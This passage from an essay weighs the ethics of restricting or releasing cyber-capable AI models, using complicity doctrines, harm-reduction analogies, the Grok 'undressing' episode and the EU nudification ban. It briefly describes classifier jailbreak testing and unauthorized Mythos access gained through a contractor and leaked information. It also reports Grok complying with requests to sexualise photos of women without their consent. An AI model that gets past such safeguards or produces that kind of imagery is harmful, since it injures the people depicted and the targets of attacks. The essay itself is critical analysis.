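The division between Fable and Mythos also lasts only as long as the classifiers work. Fable users are all using the dangerous model from behind a filter, and anyone who found a reliable way around that filter would have most of what Anthropic reserved for vetted defenders. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in brief testing. Anthropic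 thinks it is probably impossible to rule such methods out and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before people use them widely.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than the public model, but the company gave GPT-5.6 Cyber further training in exploit development. OpenAI says in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. Breaking the public model's safeguards therefore would not give an attacker everything that Daybreak Red customers have.

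OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classifies GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Star's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra model with cyber guardrails* (2026) reported that OpenAI first released the model on September 3 to businesses in Daybreak and planned a version with more cyber safeguards for paying ChatGPT users. The business version also had safeguards on its most advanced capabilities.

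Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon for a shorter period, thirteen days. It announced the model on September 30 for members of its Fairwind programme, which vets organisations and limits access to approved teams, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. It opened Argon to developers and paying subscribers on October 13, as Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reported. That gave defenders little time, since Anthropic's average for patching a serious flaw was two weeks. Google's more lasting precaution is to offer a version with specialised cyber capabilities through Fairwind. It planned to admit hundreds more partners, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

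### How well screening can work

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme and 1 per cent of them are malicious. The developer's check stops 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the honest ones. These numbers are invented, and no developer has published the real ones.

| Applicants | Applied | Admitted | Turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 10 | 90 |
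| Honest defenders | 9,900 | 9,405 | 495 |

The check is fairly accurate, but it admits 10 attackers and rejects 495 defenders. About 85 per cent of the people it rejects are defenders, because far more defenders than attackers applied.

Whether this is a good result depends on *H*, the ratio of the harm an attacker does with the extra access to the good an honest defender does. Admitting everyone produces a net benefit of 9,900 − 100*H*, screening produces 9,405 − 10*H*, and admitting nobody produces zero. Screening is better than admitting everyone if *H* is above 5.5, and better than admitting nobody if *H* is below about 940. If *H* could be 1,000, the developer should not run the programme with this check, even though the check removes nine attackers in ten.

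A second check helps less than the first. If it is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, it stops 9 of the remaining 10 attackers but rejects another 470 defenders. That is 52 defenders rejected for each attacker stopped, compared with 5.5 for the first check. The mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, since a criminal with a convincing stolen identity may pass both checks.

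Organised attackers can also apply more than once. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, a group that makes ten independent attempts has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one account. A state intelligence service could improve its odds further by recruiting someone who already works for an approved company. Screening is probably most useful against people with little money or patience, and the programme has to rely on monitoring to catch the rest.

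### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

The best-documented failure of restricted access involved unauthorized users rather than a bad application. On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They had used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

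Fortune (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group combined that person's access with information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. It said it had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the supplier's systems or affected Anthropic's own.

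Nobody has reported an attack by this group, and its members may simply have been curious, but that was luck. Checking the partners more carefully would not have kept them out, because they did not get in through a partner's application. According to Fortune, they still had access two weeks after the launch, so Anthropic either had not noticed them or had not yet cut them off. A criminal group in the same position could have spent those weeks looking for flaws. But the group apparently did not have a copy of the weights, so Anthropic could still end the group's access.

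Leaks become more likely as a programme grows. Suppose each of 50 organisations lets 100 employees and contractors use a model, and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of leaking access. The chance of at least one leak in a month is about 39 per cent. With 200 organisations, roughly the size of Project Glasswing after its expansion in June, the chance is about 86 per cent. Careful account security can reduce these odds, but a developer who wants to admit many more defenders should plan for some leaks and be able to detect them quickly.

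### Which defenders have to wait

Restricted access first protects the organisations the developer selects. Several launch partners of Project Glasswing, such as Apple and Google, already had some of the best security teams in the world. A small clinic or a local authority in a poor country may face many of the same attackers while running older software and employing no security staff. If attackers obtain a comparable model before such organisations get help, the restriction will have protected the organisations that needed help least.

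Selection can favour large organisations even if nobody intends it to. In the earlier example, half of the 9,900 honest applicants might work for large companies. If the check wrongly rejected 1 per cent of this half and 9 per cent of the others, the overall rate would still be 5 per cent, but about 445 of the 495 rejected defenders would come from outside large companies. Those applicants may have no registered business or security department to vouch for them. A developer who published only the overall rate would not reveal this disparity.

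The most important reply to the fairness objection is that people can benefit from a model they never use. If the maintainers of Linux or Firefox use it to fix a flaw, everybody who installs the update is protected, including small clinics. Few small organisations have staff who could make much use of an exploit-writing model. Giving early access to the people who maintain shared software may therefore help poor countries more than giving it to the same number of organisations in those countries.

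This reply is weaker for small organisations that use custom software no partner examines, or that are slow to install updates. Attackers can learn from a patch what was wrong, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public. Anthropic's partners were also much better at repairing their own products than volunteer maintainers were at keeping up with the reports they received, so the benefits of early access have so far been uneven.

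Developers can also provide the capability through an intermediary to those who lack it. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes approved partners, including the consultancy Accenture, that can build its cyber models into security products and managed services. A small company could then benefit without passing a check or hiring specialists, but it would have to pay the intermediary. Free help is more useful to those who cannot afford this. OpenAI says it has offered free scanning to more than 1,000 open-source projects and has announced a $1 billion initiative for defenders of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. It is unclear how much of this will reach poorer countries.

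Admitting everyone who deserves access would also admit more attackers, which justifies limiting the number of places but not giving most of them to large firms. If places are scarce, the fairest way to use them is probably to protect as many people as possible who cannot protect themselves. That could mean admitting a maintainer of a neglected software library before another bank, and paying for the maintainer's time. The objection that restricted access is unfair is strongest against programmes that choose members by invitation, and weaker against those that publish their criteria, accept applications from anyone and fund defenders who would otherwise be left out.

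### OpenAI's objection to deciding centrally

A week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI made a version of the fairness objection in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to rely on clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and to automate them over time. It also announced that it was expanding its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations.

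The argument has some force because no company can know which programmer will find the next important flaw, and many important security discoveries come from people without a famous employer. A general rule also gives the developer less opportunity to favour its own customers. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI also argues that criminals will use whatever tools are available, so trusted defenders "at every level" need to move faster than criminals can adapt.

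An identity check can establish who an applicant is, and perhaps that they have no known criminal record, but not what they intend to do. A developer that admits everyone who passes will let in more attackers than one that also asks about purpose and experience. But somebody has to judge the answers to those questions, which centralizes the decision again.

OpenAI had this problem even in April. In the same announcement, it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, the most permissive model at the time, to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Willison pointed out that people still had to apply separately for OpenAI's best security tools, and he doubted that the approach was as different from Anthropic's as OpenAI suggested.

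OpenAI has since become more selective about its highest levels of access. In August it offered Blue and Red to approved individuals as well as organisations. By the end of November individuals could no longer apply for Red, although a few had access as exceptions, and even organisations with Red needed separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI now considers, among other factors, an applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem. This criterion is sensible, but applying it takes much more judgement than checking a passport, and it will tend to favour companies with many customers.

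Blue has also become less useful to people who want the newest models. It reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, so an independent researcher who can get only Blue faces the same safeguards on Astra as the general public. Some security researchers complained in November that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's account of a TechCrunch report.

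OpenAI could fairly reply that its models had become more dangerous. In April its strongest model was at the "High" level for cyber capability, and by November GPT-6 Cyber was at "Critical". OpenAI had also said in April that models trained to be more permissive would need more restrictive deployment, so the tightening is consistent with part of its original position. It was probably right, given what the screening example shows about small numbers of attackers. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, now decides centrally who may defend themselves with its most capable tools. The remaining difference is that OpenAI admits far more people to a weaker tier.

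### The US government's restrictions in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government took a direct part in these decisions. It issued a directive against foreign nationals using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 days after their release on June 9, although Anthropic was deploying Mythos in collaboration with the government. Anthropic suspended both models for everybody, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals.

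A nationality rule is easy to state but works badly as a security check. Suppose that 80 of the 100 attackers in the screening example are foreign nationals, as are 6,000 of the 9,900 honest defenders. Barring foreigners would admit 20 attackers and turn away 6,000 defenders, while the original check would admit 10 attackers and turn away 495 defenders. The rule would exclude foreign staff at American companies and maintainers abroad whose code runs on American machines, but an attacker with a stolen American identity could still get in. It makes more sense if the main concern is keeping the capability from a rival state, though such a state is also best able to recruit an American or steal an account.

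On June 26, OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. News reports said the Trump administration had approved the first customers, but OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was participating. OpenAI would still have chosen its customers if it only had to report them, but not if it needed approval.

The government had some reason for concern, since OpenAI had found GPT-5.6 Sol competitive with Mythos Preview at writing exploits less than three months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. But OpenAI also judged that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks, and that it fell short of the Critical level. OpenAI complied with the request but objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from defenders and foreign partners who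 needed them. An executive order on vetting advanced models was supposed to lead to a more predictable process, and OpenAI said it was working with the administration on the framework and on a repeatable process for later releases.

Aspen Digital's complaint about restricting models instead of helping critical infrastructure also applies to suspending a model. Suspension doesn't help a water company that already has a list of flaws but no staff to fix them. It also interrupts the work of defenders who depend on the model, while attackers who use stolen accounts or open-weight models can continue. The Stimson Center was concerned that the response to Mythos would consolidate power over AI.

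There is nevertheless a case for involving the government. A developer earns money from the customers it admits, and it may know nothing about an applicant whom the intelligence services have watched for years. The people an attack would harm also have no say in the company's decisions, though they may be able to vote for the government. But officials will tend to refuse too many applicants, because the public is likely to blame them for an attack by someone they approved and unlikely to hear about a flaw that stayed open because they turned a defender away. They could also reward friendly companies and punish critical ones, particularly if they do not have to explain their decisions.

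The government could reasonably set minimum standards for checking applicants, warn developers about particular ones and hear appeals, while developers decide individual applications under published rules. This arrangement would use what each side knows and limit the discretion of both. Foreign defenders would still depend on rules made in Washington, and an agreement with allied governments would help only those whose governments joined it.

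The June restrictions were temporary. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to selected defenders and then made Fable 5 available again, and GPT-5.6 Sol went into general use with standard safeguards. When Google announced Argon at the end of September, it was working with the government's "voluntary process for pre-release model access", as quoted in Droid Life's *Gemini 4 Argon is Here But Not For You* (2026). Two weeks later, anyone in the United States with a $20 monthly subscription could use the model, but Google still decided who received the version with specialised cyber capabilities.

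## Complicity and the people who are harmed

Even if a developer is right that releasing a model lowers the total harm from misuse, someone attacked with the help of that model might still be right to hold the developer partly responsible. The bioethicist Travis Rieder made a similar point about American arguments over drugs, suggesting in Cato Unbound that evidence sometimes fails to persuade opponents of harm reduction because their objection is moral. They think it is wrong to help people do something bad, even if the help saves lives. Rieder replied that addiction weakens people's control over their choices, and that health care does not exist to punish bad ones. Neither reply answers the objection when a developer's customer uses a model to rob somebody.

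The objection is about complicity, which is moral responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrongdoing. Premise 3 of the argument for release, that an agent may choose the available option with the least expected harm, does not account for complicity.

### Enabling, facilitating and condoning

In his book *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, the philosopher Gregory Mellema distinguishes three forms of complicity. A person enables a harm if it would not have happened the way it did without their contribution. They facilitate it if their contribution is not necessary in this sense but makes the harm more likely. They condone it by approving of it, openly or tacitly, even if their approval does not affect whether it happens. Mellema considers enabling the most serious of the three and condoning the least.

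A dealer who sells an assassin the rifle used in a killing enables the killing, while a friend who suggests a good place to shoot from facilitates it. The dealer remains an enabler even if another shop would have sold the assassin a similar rifle, because the test concerns the killing that happened, not one that might have happened instead.

In 2020 Timothy Kirschenheiter and John Corvino used these tests to defend supervised injection sites, where people inject drugs they bring with them while staff watch for overdoses. As Krieger (2026) restates their argument in *An ethical defense of safer supply*, staff do not condone drug use, because they can offer the service without approving of it. They do not facilitate it, because studies have found that such sites do not increase drug use. They also do not enable it, because a safe room is not a key ingredient in the harm. Kirschenheiter and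 Corvino compare the room to a baseball cap sold to a murderer, which is incidental to the crime in a way that a gun is not. Their argument covers only acts that are wrong because they cause harm, so it does not answer someone who thinks drug use is wrong for another reason.

Krieger thinks the comparison with the cap fails. He argues that when someone overdoses using a programme's room or needles, the programme has supplied a key ingredient and has usually made that overdose more likely, even if drug use falls across the population. This seems more convincing for needles than for rooms, since nobody can inject without a needle, whereas most visitors to an injection room would presumably inject elsewhere without it. Krieger concludes that staff bear some responsibility for such overdoses, but he avoids blaming them by arguing that the drug use they support is not immoral.

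The test for condoning is the easiest of the three for a developer to pass, since most developers forbid misuse. But a ban is weaker evidence of disapproval if the company makes no effort to enforce it, and advertising that hints at the forbidden use can cancel out that evidence.

Facilitating harm is more of a problem. Kirschenheiter and Corvino could cite studies of drug use, but nobody keeps a comparable record of AI misuse. Even if a release reduced total harm, the developer could still have facilitated some of it. If a model helps defenders stop 40 attacks and helps attackers carry out 10 that would otherwise have failed, there are 30 fewer attacks, but the developer has still facilitated those 10.

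The defence fails most clearly on enabling. A working exploit is much more like the gun than the cap, and in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the attackers used Claude Code for most of the work. A chatbot that corrects the spelling in a fraudster's letter contributes far less, something like the cap. But a developer whose model writes exploits for attackers cannot say that it provides only accessories, and the existence of other suppliers excuses it no more than it excuses the rifle dealer. The developer cannot use Krieger's way out either, because misuse of a model is wrong by definition.

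### How much responsibility

A developer that has enabled some attacks may be more or less responsible for them. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* summarises an account by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin that makes complicity a matter of degree. On their account, someone who voluntarily contributes to a wrong is complicit if they know about their contribution and the wrong it serves, or are culpably ignorant of them, even if they do not share the wrongdoer's purpose. Including culpable ignorance matters for AI, because otherwise a company could reduce its responsibility by not monitoring its users.

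Lepora and Goodin judge complicity partly by how central a contribution is, how close it is to the wrong, and whether the contributor can reverse it. A developer that hosts a model and cuts off an attacker after one request has contributed less than a developer whose model the attacker used for weeks. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot reverse its contribution.

Contributing to a wrong, even centrally, may be less serious than committing it oneself. *Refusing to Treat Sexual Dysfunction in Sex Offenders* examines this idea through a doctor who could give testosterone therapy to a sex offender who might then harm someone. Conventional medical ethics appears to treat the doctor's wrong as less serious because the offender would be the main wrongdoer, but the article questions whether the difference is large enough to settle the matter. If doctors do deserve this leniency, it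 may be partly because their role includes a duty to treat whoever comes to them, and a software company has no comparable duty.

A developer most needs to know whether contributing to a wrong can be justified, which Mellema does not address. He treats blameless complicity as a contradiction in terms. A reviewer of *Complicity and Moral Accountability* objects that this leaves out people such as undercover police officers, who may contribute to a crime to prevent something worse. Two older doctrines give conditions for justifying such contributions.

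### Double effect and cooperation

The doctrine of double effect concerns acts that have both a good effect and a foreseeable bad one. In its usual form, it permits such an act on four conditions:

1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent intends the good effect and only foresees the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

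A doctor can meet all four conditions when giving a dying patient enough morphine to relieve severe pain, knowing that it might shorten the patient's life. If the doctor instead gives a fatal dose so that death will end the pain, this violates the second and third conditions, because death is the chosen means of relief.

Peter Clark applies the doctrine of double effect to needle exchange. The programme aims to prevent infection, and increased drug use is a foreseen but unintended possibility. Drug use is not what prevents the infections, and Clark thinks the benefit is greater than the harm. Sulmasy (2012), in *Catholic Participation in Needle- and Syringe-Exchange Programs for Injection-Drug Users*, agrees that needle exchange is permissible but thinks Clark has used the wrong doctrine. In Sulmasy's view, double effect covers only effects that flow directly from the agent's own act, and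 the Catholic doctrine on cooperation in wrongdoing applies when the harm depends on another person's decision.

That doctrine distinguishes formal from material cooperation. Cooperation is formal when the helper shares the wrongdoer's bad intention, and no good result can justify it. Material cooperation, in which the helper contributes without sharing the intention, may be permissible. Sulmasy, a physician and Franciscan friar, tests intention by asking how the helper would react if the wrong did not happen. If every drug user in a town entered treatment, the sponsors of its needle exchange would be delighted and would not try to recruit new drug users. He compares them to a parent who disapproves of an adult child's motorcycle but buys the child a helmet.

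Material cooperation is harder to justify if the wrongdoer could not do the wrong without it, or if it is close to the wrong in time and place. Sulmasy thinks needle exchange raises little concern on either count, since drug users can generally get needles elsewhere and inject later in another place. He regards an injection site as closer to the wrong. The cooperation also needs a proportionately serious reason and must not cause "scandal", which in theology means leading others to do wrong. He finds it far-fetched that people would start taking heroin because a Catholic charity handed out needles.

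Sulmasy judged the reason serious enough on the evidence available in 2012. That reason would be weaker if Packham's later estimate that opioid deaths rose is correct. Sulmasy also thought a Catholic programme had a duty to offer drug treatment alongside the needles. He doubted that the doctrine applied to addiction, because he considered addiction a disease and not a sin, but that doubt doesn't extend to developers whose models could be used for fraud or burglary.

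Sulmasy and Mellema seem to disagree about whether other suppliers matter. Sulmasy thinks the charity's cooperation is less serious because needles are available elsewhere, while Mellema thinks the gun dealer is an enabler even if there are other gun shops. The two views are compatible if the presence of other suppliers affects how strong a reason the helper needs, but not whether the helper has contributed.

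### A needle exchange, a locksmith and a developer

A locksmith who teaches a public class on opening locks expects that a burglar might occasionally attend. This case is a useful midpoint between a needle exchange and a developer that sells access to a model knowing that a small share of the buyers are criminals. The first four rows of the table apply double effect, setting aside Sulmasy's objection that a third person's choice intervenes in all three cases. The doctrine of cooperation includes the same questions about intention and the reason for helping, and adds the questions in the last three rows.

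| Question | Needle exchange | Locksmith | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the act wrong in itself? | No | No | No |
| Does the helper intend the wrong? | No | No | No, unless it wants the criminals' business |
| Is the harm a means to the good? | No | No | No, unless it needs attacks to learn from |
| Is the reason serious enough? | Yes, if the programme saves lives overall | Yes, since people need to repair and choose locks | Depends on the gain to defenders and other users |
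| Could the wrongdoer manage without this help? | Usually | Usually, by breaking a window | Depends on the other tools available |
| How close is the help to the wrong? | Fairly remote | Remote | Sometimes part of the attack itself |
| Might it lead others to do wrong? | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible, if it visibly ignores its own rules |

Suppose that one person in 1,000 is a criminal. The locksmith's class of 20 then has about a 2 per cent chance of including one, so the locksmith can reasonably believe that every student is honest. A developer with a million customers should expect about 1,000 criminals, so it cannot excuse itself by saying it thought nobody would misuse the model. This does not make selling the model worse than teaching the class, because the other 999,000 customers may benefit just as the other students do.

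Neither the locksmith nor the developer knows which of the people they serve are criminals, and this matters only until they find out. If a student asks how to open the front door of a neighbour who is on holiday, the locksmith should refuse to answer. A developer that notices similar signs of a planned crime in a customer's requests should refuse too. Selling to an anonymous crowd that includes some criminals may be permissible even if continuing to serve a known criminal is not.

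The locksmith's help ends with the class, but a hosted model can write the exploit during the attack, without the developer having checked whose system is the target. This closeness calls for a stronger reason for providing the help, and for closer monitoring. Publishing the weights puts more distance between the developer and any particular attack, which would count in the developer's favour under the traditional test. That looks like a flaw in the test, because the developer gains the distance by giving up its power to intervene. Asking whether the contribution is reversible, as Lepora and Goodin do, leads to a more sensible answer.

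Revenue from misuse can change the developer's intention. If criminals provide a thousandth of its revenue, the developer could lose them all without noticing and would have no reason to win them back. If abusers made up a large share of a feature's paying users, the developer would notice their loss and might design the feature to keep them. It would then fail Sulmasy's test, because its plans would depend on the misuse continuing.

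A developer that releases a model to learn about misuse risks violating the third condition, because the injuries of the first victims might become its means of protecting later ones. It meets the condition if it would be just as happy to discover that nobody misused the model, but not if it needs real attacks as data and delays stopping them to collect more, however useful the resulting safeguards are.

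Both doctrines require a developer to weigh the harm against the benefit, so a developer who relies on either must still estimate the harm. A locksmith who could teach the same homeowners and apprentices without admitting burglars would have no good reason to admit them. Similarly, the benefit to defenders can justify a general release only to the extent that a restricted release would not provide it.

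### The objection from victims

The people injured by a release have their own complaint, because they did not agree to the risk and may get nothing from the model. Even if fewer people suffered overall, that does not explain why they should have been among those who did.

The strength of this complaint depends on whose risk changed. In an invented example, each of 5,000 large organisations and 5,000 small ones has a 1 per cent chance of a serious break-in next year, so about 100 break-ins are expected in all.

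| Decision | Large organisations | Small organisations | Total break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| General release that helps all equally | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| General release that helps mainly large organisations | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Release only to vetted defenders | 5 | 50 | 55 |

If the release helps all organisations equally, each one's risk falls to 0.6 per cent. Some of the 60 victims might have escaped without the release, but before anyone knew who the victims would be, every organisation had a reason to want the release. That makes the victims' complaint much weaker, although they did not consent, since nobody asked them. If the release helps mainly large organisations, the risk for small ones rises to 1.1 per cent. The small organisations had no reason to agree to that, and the lower total number of victims reflects only gains to others.

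Someone who judges policies by the total harm they cause will reply that a break-in at a large organisation is no less bad than one at a small organisation. In the uneven case, withholding the model would spare five small organisations but leave 45 large ones to suffer break-ins that the model could have prevented. Those 45, and the patients or customers whose data they hold, did not consent to being left unprotected either. If every victim could veto the decision that harmed them, the developer could neither release the model nor withhold it.

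This reply is strong because withholding a model harms real people, even though nobody can name them. If Anthropic had kept Mythos entirely to itself, many of the flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox would presumably have remained exploitable for longer, and attackers might have used some of them against people who never knew a remedy existed.

Still, the small organisations can complain that the developer gave attackers a tool, while the large ones can complain only that it withheld protection. Most people think giving attackers a tool is harder to justify, though not impossible when far more people need the protection. Preventing 45 break-ins might well justify causing five if those were the only options. But releasing the model only to vetted defenders would protect the large organisations equally well without increasing anyone's risk, so the five additional victims have a valid complaint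 even if there are fewer break-ins overall.

King (2020), in *Harm Reduction*, contends that people usually justify harm reduction programmes by their effect on net harm, but that the programmes' distinctive moral imperative is not utilitarian. If he is right, a developer who defends a release only by its effect on net harm is making a different moral argument from the one behind needle exchange.

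Weinstock (2020), in *Disagreement, Unenforceability, and Harm Reduction*, distinguishes two grounds for harm reduction: the state cannot enforce a ban, or reasonable people disagree about whether the activity is wrong. The second may support tolerating drug use, but reasonable people agree that strangers may not break into a hospital's computers. A developer can therefore appeal only to the difficulty of preventing misuse, which is no reason to tolerate misuse that the developer could reasonably prevent.

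### Grok and the images of January 2026

Sexualised images of real people are a hard case because the software that makes them also has many legitimate uses, but the person pictured usually gets none of the benefit. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI let all users of its chatbot Grok generate and edit images, according to a later lawsuit. Grok is built into the social network X, so users could tag it under someone's photograph and ask it to change the person's clothes.

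Gold (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'* that the trend may have started with adult-content creators asking for sexualised pictures of themselves to use as marketing. Almost immediately, other users made similar requests about women who did not appear to have consented. Because the requests could be nearly identical, a filter based only on their wording could not distinguish the two groups.

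AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between December 25 and January 1. Of the images showing people, 53 per cent showed someone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. About 2 per cent of the images showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger, although Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* (2026) notes that an AI model estimated the ages. These figures do not show how many of the people consented.

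A Reuters count, described in Dawn's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X*, is much smaller but more relevant. In ten minutes, users asked Grok 102 times to edit photographs of people so that they appeared to be wearing bikinis. Most of the targets were young women. Grok complied fully at least 21 times and partly another seven times. Some users called Musk "complicit".

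Governments reacted within days. French ministers and members of parliament reported the images to prosecutors, who added them to an existing investigation of X, according to Antena 3's *Chatbotul Grok al lui Musk, criticat dur*. Ofcom, the British regulator, gave X until January 9 to explain how it was protecting users and then opened a formal investigation. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. Non-paying users then lost the ability to generate or edit images with Grok, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

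The limit makes some sense as harm reduction, because it probably reduced the number of images and a payment makes a user easier to trace. But it did not protect a woman whose picture a subscriber altered, and the company now earned money from that subscriber. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026. Virginia claims that the change "simply made that generation profitable" and alleges that users could still make such images through a separate app and website.

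By Mellema's tests, xAI almost certainly enabled the abuse, because Grok produced the pictures. The fact that Photoshop could have produced something similar doesn't excuse xAI, just as the existence of other gun shops doesn't excuse the rifle dealer. The feature also facilitated the abuse by making it as easy as posting a reply.

The evidence on condoning is mixed. The company's rules prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, and it suspended some accounts. But Musk reposted bikini pictures of himself and others as the trend spread, and an unnamed source told CNN that he had resisted stricter safeguards. Virginia alleges that the company removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" to attract users. Even if a court agrees, this would not quite amount to formal cooperation, because a company can want sexual content without wanting it made without consent. The company,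 since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, says that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. It also says it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, and it has sued some of the users it accuses.

The aggregative reply is much weaker here than in cybersecurity. A model that finds software flaws also helps people repair them, so withholding it could leave a hospital's server unpatched. Withholding a model's ability to undress strangers in photographs would do no comparable harm. Some adult performers would lose a marketing tool, and a cautious filter would sometimes refuse to edit a harmless holiday photograph, but those losses are small beside the humiliation of people who never agreed to take part. xAI could have blocked such edits and left the rest of the image generator available, so the general benefits of image generation are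 not the serious reason that material cooperation requires.

### The European prohibition

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has prohibited AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The wording quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexually explicit activities, unless that person has explicitly consented to the material in question. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material.

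A provider can break the law by offering a system intended for making such material, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and makes the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The first case resembles formal cooperation. The second covers some material cooperation, because a provider can be liable without wanting anyone to misuse its product. Those who deploy a system break the law only if they use it to make the material.

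The second rule extends the approach of guidelines from 2025, which held providers responsible for safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, as summarised in WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing about nudification apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

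Mediafax's *UE interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” cu inteligență artificială* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said removing images after the harm is done is not nearly enough. Anderljung and Hazell's general preference for late intervention does not suit this case, because a deleted picture may already have reached the victim's classmates or employer, and blocking it beforehand places little burden on legitimate users.

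The law considers whether the person depicted gave permission, not how many images were made, so a provider without adequate safeguards cannot defend itself by showing that its subscription fee halved the abuse. But the ban may not cover much of what happened on X, because it applies to intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, and many of the Grok pictures showed adults in bikinis or underwear. Whether it covers a transparent bikini may depend on the Commission's guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

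The law requires providers to take "reasonable and adequate" measures that reliably prevent the material, and to correct misuse that they observe or that others report. It does not guarantee that nobody will be harmed, and some users will presumably still get past good safeguards. The victims will have a complaint against those users, and perhaps a claim to compensation from the provider. But a provider that built in safeguards, unlike one that left them out, can tell the victims that it took reasonable steps to protect them.

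## The claim that someone worse will release it anyway

In *Against Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who cannot find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. When George objects that he opposes chemical warfare, the older man replies that the laboratory will continue even if he refuses, and that the job would go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably push the research harder.

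A utilitarian, who judges acts by the total good and harm they produce, would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams doubts this is right, because it ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. Pomona College's course notes *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) distinguish this objection from one Williams emphasises more, that nobody can think like a utilitarian and keep their integrity. George would have to abandon a deep conviction whenever someone less scrupulous was ready to replace him.

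A utilitarian might call George's refusal squeamish, since the victims of a faster weapons programme have far more at stake than his feelings. Williams replies that this charge adds no new consideration and only invites George to see his feelings as a utilitarian would. That is fair, but the victims would still have a complaint, and George's integrity does little to answer it.

A developer that releases a dangerous model because a less careful rival soon will is reasoning like the older chemist in Williams's example. This is the worse-actor argument, the claim that an agent may do something objectionable because a worse agent would otherwise do it with worse results. George's choice is fairly private, so Williams thinks it would hardly set a precedent. But a developer's release is public, and rivals can cite it to defend their own, which gives the developer a reason to hold the model back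 that George doesn't have for refusing the job.

### When a worse actor matters

Wisor (2014), in *The moral problem of worse actors*, gives the argument a precise form. It applies when four conditions hold:

1. Other things being equal, agent A ought not to do the act.
2. A worse agent, B, intends to do it if A does not, with much worse consequences.
3. A can easily and reliably foresee both B's intention and how much worse the consequences would be.
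4. Only one agent can do the act at a time, so A blocks B by doing it.

One of his examples is Talisman Oil, a Canadian company that owned part of an oil venture in Sudan around 2000. The venture's revenue helped the Sudanese government fight a civil war that killed many civilians. Campaigners put heavy pressure on Talisman, which sold its stake to an Indian oil company. The buyer cared less about human rights campaigns and was less likely to improve security, labour and environmental practices. The Canadian government, which had regularly pressed Sudan over abuses, lost influence.

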